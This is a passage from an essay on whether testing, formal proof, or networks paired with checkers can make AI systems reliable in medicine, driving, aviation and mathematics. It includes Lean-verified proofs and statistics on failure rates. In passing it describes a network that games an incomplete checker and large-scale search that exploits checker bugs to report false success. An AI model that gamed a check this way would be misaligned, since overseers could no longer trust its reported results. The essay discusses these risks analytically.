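Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care. Doctors had to type in the details of each case, a session could take half an hour, and the program had no connection to the hospital's records. Its rules covered only some infections, and experts would have had to keep revising them as new drugs and resistant bacteria appeared. Only this last difficulty comes from writing rules by hand. A neural network that needed half an hour of typing would probably have gone unused too. MYCIN is therefore weaker evidence against symbolic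 reasoning than its reputation suggests, and it also shows that a high test score does not guarantee a useful system.

Rule-based drug alerts did reach the clinic, and they give better evidence. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against a list of rules, such as which drugs interact, and shows a warning if a rule applies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts. Doctors overrode roughly half of them, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

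The logic in these systems is usually faultless. If two drugs are listed as interacting and the patient is taking both, the warning follows. But whether the prescription is dangerous for that patient also depends on the dose, the length of treatment and what the doctor already knows. Rule-writers who want to miss nothing write broad rules, which produce constant warnings, and busy doctors start to dismiss them. The inappropriate overrides suggest that some of the dismissed warnings mattered. While a false alarm in chip or railway verification takes up an engineer's time, frequent false alarms in a clinic can lead doctors to ignore a true one.

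### The Epic sepsis model

Learned systems can produce the same flood. Epic, which sells electronic health records to American hospitals, also offered a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The original version was a logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network, but its weights also came from data, and the main evidence for it was its measured performance.

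Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

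Some of the drop probably came from definitions, since Epic had identified sepsis largely from billing codes and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. This difference is part of the problem, because a hospital that read "0.83" had no easy way of knowing how sepsis had been defined.

Advocates of measurement reply that the failure calls for better trials, not proof. A verified version of the model would have computed the same scores and missed the same two-thirds of cases. Researchers exposed the failure by measuring the model's performance where doctors were using it, and hospitals could have measured its performance themselves before they switched it on.

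The reply is right about proof, at least for this model, but it means measured performance has to meet a much higher standard. Someone independent has to test the system on the people it will serve, using an outcome that matters to them, and repeat the test when the system or the population changes. Figures from the seller or from other hospitals are not enough. MASAI meets most of that standard for one AI system in Sweden. The IIHS study comes close for Waymo, but only because Waymo chose to publish its mileage, and Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Hinton's argument depends on knowing the cure rate, so a hospital that installs a model based only on a brochure cannot use it.

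### The argument from scale

Advocates of learned systems also expect these systems to increase their advantage over hand-written rules. The best-known source for this claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method in which programs learn by trial and error). Sutton finds the same pattern across 70 years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Programs built on researchers' own understanding of the problem did better at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook them. Sutton concludes that such methods win by a large margin in the end, as computing keeps getting cheaper.

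If that is right, a team that writes rules for recognising pedestrians is likely to lose to one that trains a larger network on more pictures. The history of computer vision since 2012 supports this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had designed important features of those networks by hand, including the structure that lets them recognise an object anywhere in a picture. His objection qualifies the lesson, but it is not a reason to go back to defining a pedestrian by hand.

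The trend is a poor guide to when networks will outperform people. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because networks would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder, he now concedes he spoke too soon and focused too narrowly on image analysis, and he expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. MASAI fits his later view better, since radiologists did fewer readings but still read every mammogram.

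Sutton's argument doesn't supply a guarantee either, because a lower error rate is still an average. Reaching very low error rates through scale may also take a great deal of computing. If ten times as much computing halves a system's errors, going from one error in a thousand to one in a billion takes about 20 halvings, and so about 10^20 times as much computing. The true rate of improvement varies from task to task and may be much better, but a system can improve steadily on average and still be far from the reliability expected in aviation.

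Sutton's lesson also leaves room for some symbolic methods. He names learning and search as two methods that make good use of more computing, and a SAT solver searches when it looks for a counterexample. In his chess and Go examples, the programs that beat the best human players used search or learning to choose strong moves, but programmers had written down exactly which moves were legal.

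## The view that networks should propose and symbolic checkers decide

In AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, a neural network suggests promising moves and the game's written rules limit it to legal ones. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* groups AlphaGo with AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system in which a network proposes the steps of a mathematical proof and Lean checks them. Neither system can explain why a particular move or step looked promising, but people can still rely on AlphaProof's proofs because Lean has checked every step. Kong and colleagues want high-stakes systems to divide the work the same way wherever the problem allows it.

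This division of labor makes sense because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by dividing by each prime number in turn takes 24 attempts, but confirming that 89 and 97 are the factors takes only one multiplication. That multiplication is equally convincing whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

The gap between finding a solution and checking one widens as problems grow. A formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10^30 possible assignments. Good solvers avoid trying most of them, but no known method is fast on every formula. Checking one proposed assignment takes a single pass through the formula. Checking is harder when the answer is "there is no solution", because the evidence must rule out every assignment and can be enormously long. This is a limitation for safety work, since railway engineers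 hope to find that no assignment breaks the requirement.

### Propose, check, retry

Kong and colleagues call their design Proposer-Verifier-Solver. It handles a problem in five steps:

1. A neural network, the proposer, suggests a complete answer.
2. A checking program, the verifier, tests the answer against every constraint.
3. If the answer satisfies them all, the system returns it.
4. If not, the verifier lists the violations, such as two 5s in row 3. The system adds the list to the network's input and the network tries again, with its weights unchanged.
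5. If the network is still failing after a fixed number of attempts, a conventional solver takes over. It returns a correct answer or a proof that none exists.

Any answer the system returns is guaranteed either to satisfy the constraints or to be a verified proof that nothing does. This is because the system returns answers only at step 3, after they pass the check, or at step 5, from a solver that never gives a wrong answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the network. It would hold even if the network filled in digits at random, though almost every puzzle would then go to the solver.

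However, the guarantee doesn't limit how long the solver takes, which might be years on a large scheduling problem. Kong and colleagues suggest that when a check runs out of time, the system should fall back on a safe template, an answer prepared in advance. A railway can hold its trains at red signals, but a hospital may have no equally safe default for a patient who needs urgent treatment.

Many AI agents can already call a solver, but the call is optional. Kong and colleagues think this is too weak, because a language model may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly, or discard the solver's result when it conflicts with the model's own answer. They therefore make the check compulsory, which stops the model from skipping or overruling the solver. It does not prevent mistranslation, because the checker can only use the constraints it receives.

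The constraints also have to be complete. A Sudoku checker that tested the rows, columns and boxes but ignored the starting digits would accept the same finished grid for every puzzle, so a network trained to pass that check could learn to produce only that grid.

The three conditions that Kong and colleagues set for their design exclude many tasks. People must be able to write down the rules, which excludes recognising a tumour. Checking an answer must be much easier than finding it, which excludes many claims that a plan is the best possible one, because confirming that can be as hard as finding the plan. Breaking a rule must also have significant consequences, because otherwise nobody has much reason to write the rules down.

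### What the Sudoku results show

SATNet's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 3.2% on Sudokus with fewer starting digits. The later network AKOrN reached 89.5% on those puzzles by generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each and voting among them. In the proposed design, the checker would accept AKOrN's correct solutions and the solver would handle the remaining 10.5% of puzzles, bringing the total to 100%.

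That 100% is more a consequence of the design than an experimental finding. The 89.5% is AKOrN's previously published accuracy, and a solver that can finish every remaining puzzle always brings the total to 100%.

The timings are less favourable to the network. Kong and colleagues put one run of a network at about 10 milliseconds and a check at under a microsecond. But Tdoku, the conventional Sudoku solver used as the fallback, needs only about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, so the network takes more than 200 times as long. Anyone who only wanted solved Sudokus would send every puzzle straight to Tdoku. The results illustrate how a checker makes an unreliable network safe to use, but they give no reason to use the network. That reason has to come from problems where conventional solvers are slow or cannot read the input.

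A photograph of a puzzle is one such input. NeurASP's network only has to read the digits and needed 25 training examples, while a network that also had to learn the rules needed 216,000. Kong and colleagues concede that the two networks were learning different tasks, and they regard that as the advantage of writing the rules down.

The solver still cannot correct a misread digit. If a network reads each digit with 99.9% accuracy and a puzzle starts with 25 digits, it will misread at least one digit in about one puzzle in 40. Some of these errors will be noticed because the misread puzzle has no solution, but others will not.

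Kong and colleagues also argue that larger networks will still need a checker, but some of their evidence is weak. They cite GPT-5's score of 33% on the challenge set of Sudoku-Bench, a collection of puzzles designed to test creative reasoning. That score dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what later models can do. They also cite a theorem that a network approximating any computable function will give wrong answers on some inputs. This is too strong, because a small network can compute simple functions exactly. Such theorems are usually proved by constructing a task that a given program fails, and the same construction works against symbolic programs. There are also only finitely many ordinary Sudoku puzzles, so a large enough table of answers would cover them all.

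Their argument from the speed of checking is stronger. Even if a network reached 99.99% accuracy, a check that takes less than a microsecond would catch the remaining errors. This argument doesn't depend on networks being bad at Sudoku, so it will still apply as they improve.

### What passing the check is worth

Kong and colleagues find the same pattern in three other fields, but the checks are of very different strength.

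| Task | Success without the loop | Success with it | What passing the check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with fewer starting digits | 89.5% | 100% | The solution is correct for the puzzle as entered |
| Routes with 100 stops and time windows | 61.8% | 99.97% | The route meets its constraints, but may not be the shortest |
| Python exercises | 80% | 91% | The program passes the chosen tests |
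| Formal mathematics problems in Lean | about 53% | 95.08% | The theorem follows from Lean's axioms |

The figures for routes and mathematics compare different systems, so better networks probably account for part of the improvement.

The Python result does not belong with the others. GPT-4 wrote programs, wrote its own tests for them, and tried again when a program failed. If GPT-4 misunderstood the exercise, it could write a wrong program and a wrong test that agree with each other. Kong and colleagues label the final figures in their comparison "certified", but for the programs that word is too strong. (Proving that a program meets a specification would be a different matter.)

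In mathematics, no conventional solver can settle every question, so there is no complete fallback when the network fails to find a proof. The system can still be guaranteed never to return a wrong proof, but it may return no proof at all. That is acceptable for many high-stakes uses, because a person can take over when the system has no answer.

Kong and colleagues accept that real problems are messier than Sudoku and propose checking whatever parts can be stated formally. In drug discovery, for example, a checker can enforce the rules about how atoms bond while a network estimates whether the molecule is toxic. They call this partial certification "strictly better than zero certification". That is true as long as nobody takes it as proof that the molecule is safe, because a molecule can obey every bonding rule and still be toxic.

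### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The approach has gone furthest in mathematics, where checking by human readers can be slow and inconclusive. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of packing spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was still only "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, and the project ran from 2003 to 2014.

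Most of that effort goes into formalisation, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap, and Wiles published a corrected version in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a formalisation project that people expected to take years.

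Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof. At first they lost track of each other's work. They succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, so that each copy could choose a useful one to prove next. A researcher gave occasional instructions about priorities. The finished proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Roughly 7% of its substantive lines came from the failed early attempts, which would annoy a human reader but doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

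This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily confirm details such as how little help Claude received. Anyone can check the proof, though, by running Lean on the code Anthropic published. Buzzard reviewed the result and said that it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematicians understood and accepted Wiles's argument before Claude formalised it, but they had no such assurance about the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026.

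The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), where s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. When the real part is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other s except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed.

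According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began serious work with Claude on 6 October and reached the proof in mid-November. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. He acknowledged that the proof used methods outside his expertise. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that the announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut.

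A reader judging by the source would have had good reasons for doubt. The author had not mastered all of the mathematics, a language model had supplied key ideas, and his employer stood to gain from the publicity. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct the next day. (Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean.)

### Four questions for a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean. He had his own reasons for caring about this. skybrian, in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, quotes him as saying that he turned to Lean after he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details. As Xataka summarises them, the questions are:

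1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?

No proof checker can confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people have to read it. Here the statement is one line: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. That line was already in Mathlib, and Alpöge did not write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the line and the theory behind it.

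The line would still be worthless if Mathlib had defined ζ wrongly. But mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series (#19131)*, which added the line, also proves that ζ equals the usual infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so Mathlib's ζ must be the one that Riemann studied.

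Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same export, a file containing the raw proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched all 61.5 billion bytes. So the proof does not depend on anything peculiar to Alpöge's computer.

An author could define a second, easier "Riemann hypothesis" somewhere in 17 million lines and prove that instead. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only the statement, using Mathlib but none of Alpöge's code. Two independent programs confirmed that his theorem was identical to the statement in that file. An author could also cheat by assuming the hypothesis as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

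**Faults in Lean.** Several proof checkers examined the export. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of computing steps. The export is plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not affect these checks.

In their joint statement, which IT之家 (2026) reprints in full, the communities certify "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". They list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export was still unfinished on 22 November. Both accounts can be true if someone else finished first. Either way, the kernel had accepted each module separately.

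Alpöge's library also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, and Sutherland's checks covered that version too. But that result does not extend to every function for which mathematicians have made a similar conjecture, as unwire.hk points out in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

### When the checker is wrong

Faults in Lean were a practical concern. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because of a bug in its kernel. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another researcher reported the bug three days later and they released a fix within an hour.

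Several checkers are better than one, but their errors are not fully independent. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reassurance that separately written kernels are unlikely to share a bug, and nanoda did not share the Collatz bug. But the Lean developers (2026) warned that one false proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated. Lean's release notes also describe another kernel bug for which nanoda accepted the same bogus proof.

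Such bugs are more dangerous when a network searches on a large scale. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million bad proofs. A mathematician who submits ten bad proofs in a lifetime will almost certainly have none accepted. But if a system could generate ten million bad proofs of a false theorem, the checker would accept about ten on average, and the system would stop at the first and report success. Kong and colleagues describe their design as placing no trust in the network, but this means the correctness of its results depends entirely on the checker.

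For the Riemann proof, the best protection came from two checkers, con-leche and con-ron. Each comes with a formal proof, relative to the axioms of set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Readers still have to trust some things, such as the hardware and those axioms. But a fault would now have to be missed by these two programs and all the others. Nobody has reported any sign of one, and Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero".

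### A correct proof that nobody understands

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, was undecided about the prize in early December. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes him saying the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

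His hesitation is compatible with the Lean result, because a mathematical proof normally both shows that a statement is true and helps readers understand why. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof, but thought that an argument that passed the computer's check would very probably satisfy him too. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft explaining the methods, which may help mathematicians understand the proof.

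How much this matters outside mathematics depends on who uses the result. A train passenger is just as safe if no one finds the safety proof illuminating, but engineers who later modify the system need to know which parts of the design the proof depends on. A person refused a pension needs a reason short enough to read and dispute, which 17 million lines of valid logic would not provide.

Even in mathematics, people can disagree about whether a formal statement captures the original question, and more machine checking cannot settle the disagreement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed Lean's checks, as well as checkers that members of the community had built, but that mathematicians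 were still debating whether it answered the institute's question.

Mathematicians could prove that Mathlib's ζ was the right function because they already agreed on what would make it right, but most high-stakes fields lack that kind of agreement. Nobody can prove in the same way that a form's definition of "unable to work" is the right one. A checker could confirm that an office had calculated a pension correctly from the recorded facts, but a person would first have to judge whether the applicant could work.

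## Can testing establish a very low failure rate?

When nobody can write down what a system must do, people have to judge it by its record. The three views first disagree over whether a good record is enough. Advocates of measurement trust it, but advocates of proof object that some fields tolerate so few failures that no practical test could show a system to be safe enough. Much of this dispute can be settled with arithmetic.

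### The rule of three

A system that fails once in a million trials will usually get through a thousand without a failure. Passing every trial therefore doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, and the number of trials determines how high the rate could plausibly be.

Let p be the probability of failure in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of passing all n trials is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest p they cannot rule out satisfies

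(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/n after n trials with no failures. If a program reads 3,000 scans without a mistake, its error rate is probably no worse than 1 in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials if none fail, or about 4.7/p if one does.

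The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The best-known target of this kind comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites American guidance that catastrophic failures in civil airliners must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even a system that just met this target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The guidance left software faults out of the number, but Littlewood and Strigini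 argue that a limit based on passenger risk has to cover every cause.

By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying non-stop would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of 10,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing until it failed would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running continuously.

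They then considered a common workaround, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs causing frequent failures show up first, so those that remain are increasingly hard to find. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

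Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Neural networks trained on similar data probably share weaknesses for the same reason.

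A practical test may not reveal shared failures either. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century is less than a million hours, so even a test that long would probably include no joint failure, and engineers could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars for the RAND Corporation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour.

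The required record depends heavily on the target:

| Claim | Failure-free record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks, at one simulated demand a minute |
| No more reported crashes than human drivers | 1.6 million miles | 1 month with 100 cars |
| No more reported injuries than human drivers | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |
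| No more deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| At most 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 100 years with 10,000 aircraft |

These are minimum figures, because real cars do crash. Tests of this length would also show only that the car is no worse than the benchmark. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone.

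Kalra and Paddock asked how a company could demonstrate safety before releasing its cars. Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles make their assumed fleet of 100 cars a poor guide to how long a test would take today. But Waymo covered much of that distance while carrying passengers on public streets, so the total doesn't show how quickly a company could test its cars before release.

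A company can reduce this problem by starting with a small fleet and expanding as the evidence improves. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier research that ties each stage of expansion to a cautious prediction based on the safe driving so far. Starting small limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, but it can't remove the risk to the first passengers.

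### The same roads and the same car

The rule of three holds only if future inputs resemble past ones and the system does not change. Strigini repeated this point about RAND's calculation in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He added that RAND's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

A change in road conditions can change a car's crash rate even when the car itself stays the same. Suppose a car crashes once per 10 million miles on dry roads and once per 100,000 miles in snow. If one test mile in 1,000 is snowy, the car will average about 1.1 crashes per 10 million miles. If the company then launches it in a city where one mile in ten is snowy, the average will be about 11, even though the test was accurate for the mix of roads it covered.

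Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Strictly, then, the count returns to zero whenever the software changes. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, drives 150 million miles annually. If the company releases a new version every month, each version drives only 12.5 million miles. Even with no deaths, the rule of three can show only that a version's death rate is below 24 per 100 million miles, about 22 times the human rate. Another ten years of driving at that pace of releases would not improve the bound for any single version.

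In conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one part. Retraining a neural network can alter all of its weights at once, so it is harder to argue that everything that worked before still works. Resetting the test count to zero after retraining is still too severe in most cases, since a company usually has some reason to think the new version is no worse, but it is hard to judge how strong that reason is.

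### Counting what people already know

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to do this called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian statistics combines test results with what people had reason to believe beforehand. Normally an assessor has to estimate, before the test, how likely every possible failure rate is. Few people could justify such detailed estimates, and when the test produces no failures, an arbitrary choice of estimates can determine the answer.

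The conservative version requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. It then uses whichever detailed belief consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its car's death rate is no higher than the human rate. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous. The odds that the car is safer are therefore 9 to 1, but 95% confidence requires 19 to 1.

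Over 69 million miles, the safer car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the more dangerous car has a 47% chance, so a record with no deaths is about 2.1 times as likely from the safer car. Multiplying the starting odds of 9 to 1 by 2.1 gives the required 19 to 1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough, rather than 275 million. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles.

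The road test is shorter, but most of the final confidence comes from the initial belief, which the driving raised only from 90% to 95%. Someone still has to justify the 90%, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the justification could come from verifying a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning. The shorter road test would then depend partly on a proof about that system.

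A single death can also greatly increase the mileage needed. Under a stricter limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 186 million miles for a car with no deaths, while Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.9 billion for a car with one. The initial belief allows the safer car to be almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not the safer one.

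The method can also calculate how many further miles a car must drive after an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The number can be this high because the calculation includes no prior confidence in the new version itself, only the engineers' belief about how it compares with the old one. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city that it believes is no more dangerous.

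These calculations also need detailed records. For example, a safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking in an emergency. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

### Faster tests and simulated ones

Systems that rarely have to act are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to their target failure rate takes about 16 months instead of more than a million years. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers can test it on thousands of simulated emergencies. This approach doesn't speed up testing for a flight-control computer, which already handles ten or more inputs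 a second.

Simulation can also concentrate on rare dangers. Suppose a child runs into the road once per million miles. Engineers can simulate a million such incidents without simulating the trillion miles of ordinary driving. If the car hits nobody, the rule of three puts its rate of such collisions below about three per trillion miles. But the accuracy of that figure depends on the estimate of how often children run out and on the realism of the simulated children. The figure also leaves out dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

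Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the answers is right. For a network that interprets camera images, the marking program needs a correct record of what each image shows. A simulator can supply that record because it generated the image, but real roads may look different from simulated ones.

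### When testing is enough

Testing can establish a failure rate when testers can collect enough data before the system or its surroundings change. This is possible for many serious uses. Researchers could compare two breast-screening programmes because cancers are common enough to count. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave another example, robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough errors that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

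Before a new flight-control system carries passengers, testing alone cannot establish that its catastrophic failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours. Prior evidence can shorten the test, but to make up for a shortfall of several orders of magnitude in test hours, the assessor would have to be almost certain already that the system meets the target. This limit comes from the number of trials, so it applies to any neural network, however accurate.

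Engineers can sometimes avoid needing such a low failure rate from one piece of software. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore needed separate safety mechanisms, so that a software failure alone would not cause an accident. Testing can support a rate of one in 10,000, because the rule of three requires about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is feasible. By 2011, however, the target for a proposed British reactor's protection system was one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target for Sizewell B about 20 years earlier.

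### Why a proof gives no failure rate

A correct proof shows that the software never breaks the proved rule, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. If the proof or an assumption is wrong, we still don't know how often the software will fail. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat verification as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software has no relevant faults.

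Confidence that a system has no dangerous faults can be more useful than a bound on its failure rate, especially if the system will run for a long time. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a controller has no dangerous software faults. There is then at least a 99% chance that such a fault will never cause a failure, whether the controller runs for a year or a century. By contrast, if a system fails on average once in 10 million hours, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each per year has about a 95% chance of at least one failure within a year.

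But 99% confidence is far from enough to establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. If there is a 1% chance that the software fails once in 1,000 hours, its average failure rate is one in 100,000 hours.

Confidence in proof also needs evidence, such as how earlier proofs turned out. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who begins with no opinion about a method and has seen it succeed in all n of its uses. The chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98. Paris's Line 14 and the seL4 kernel, which both have clean records, would count as two successes if the systems were similar enough to compare. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

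Butler and Finelli accept that experiments cannot show whether formal verification or redundant programs work better at the very low failure rates aviation requires. Advocates of proof therefore have to rely on reasoning about the system, as advocates of measurement do when they extrapolate from a short test.

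## Does a proof about a model hold in the real world?

Many of a proof's assumptions are about a model, which is a simplified description of the software and its surroundings. In the 1980s, two critics argued that advocates of proof overlooked this. The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith warned that the model may not match the world, and the philosopher of science James Fetzer argued that no mathematical proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do.

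### Smith and the moon

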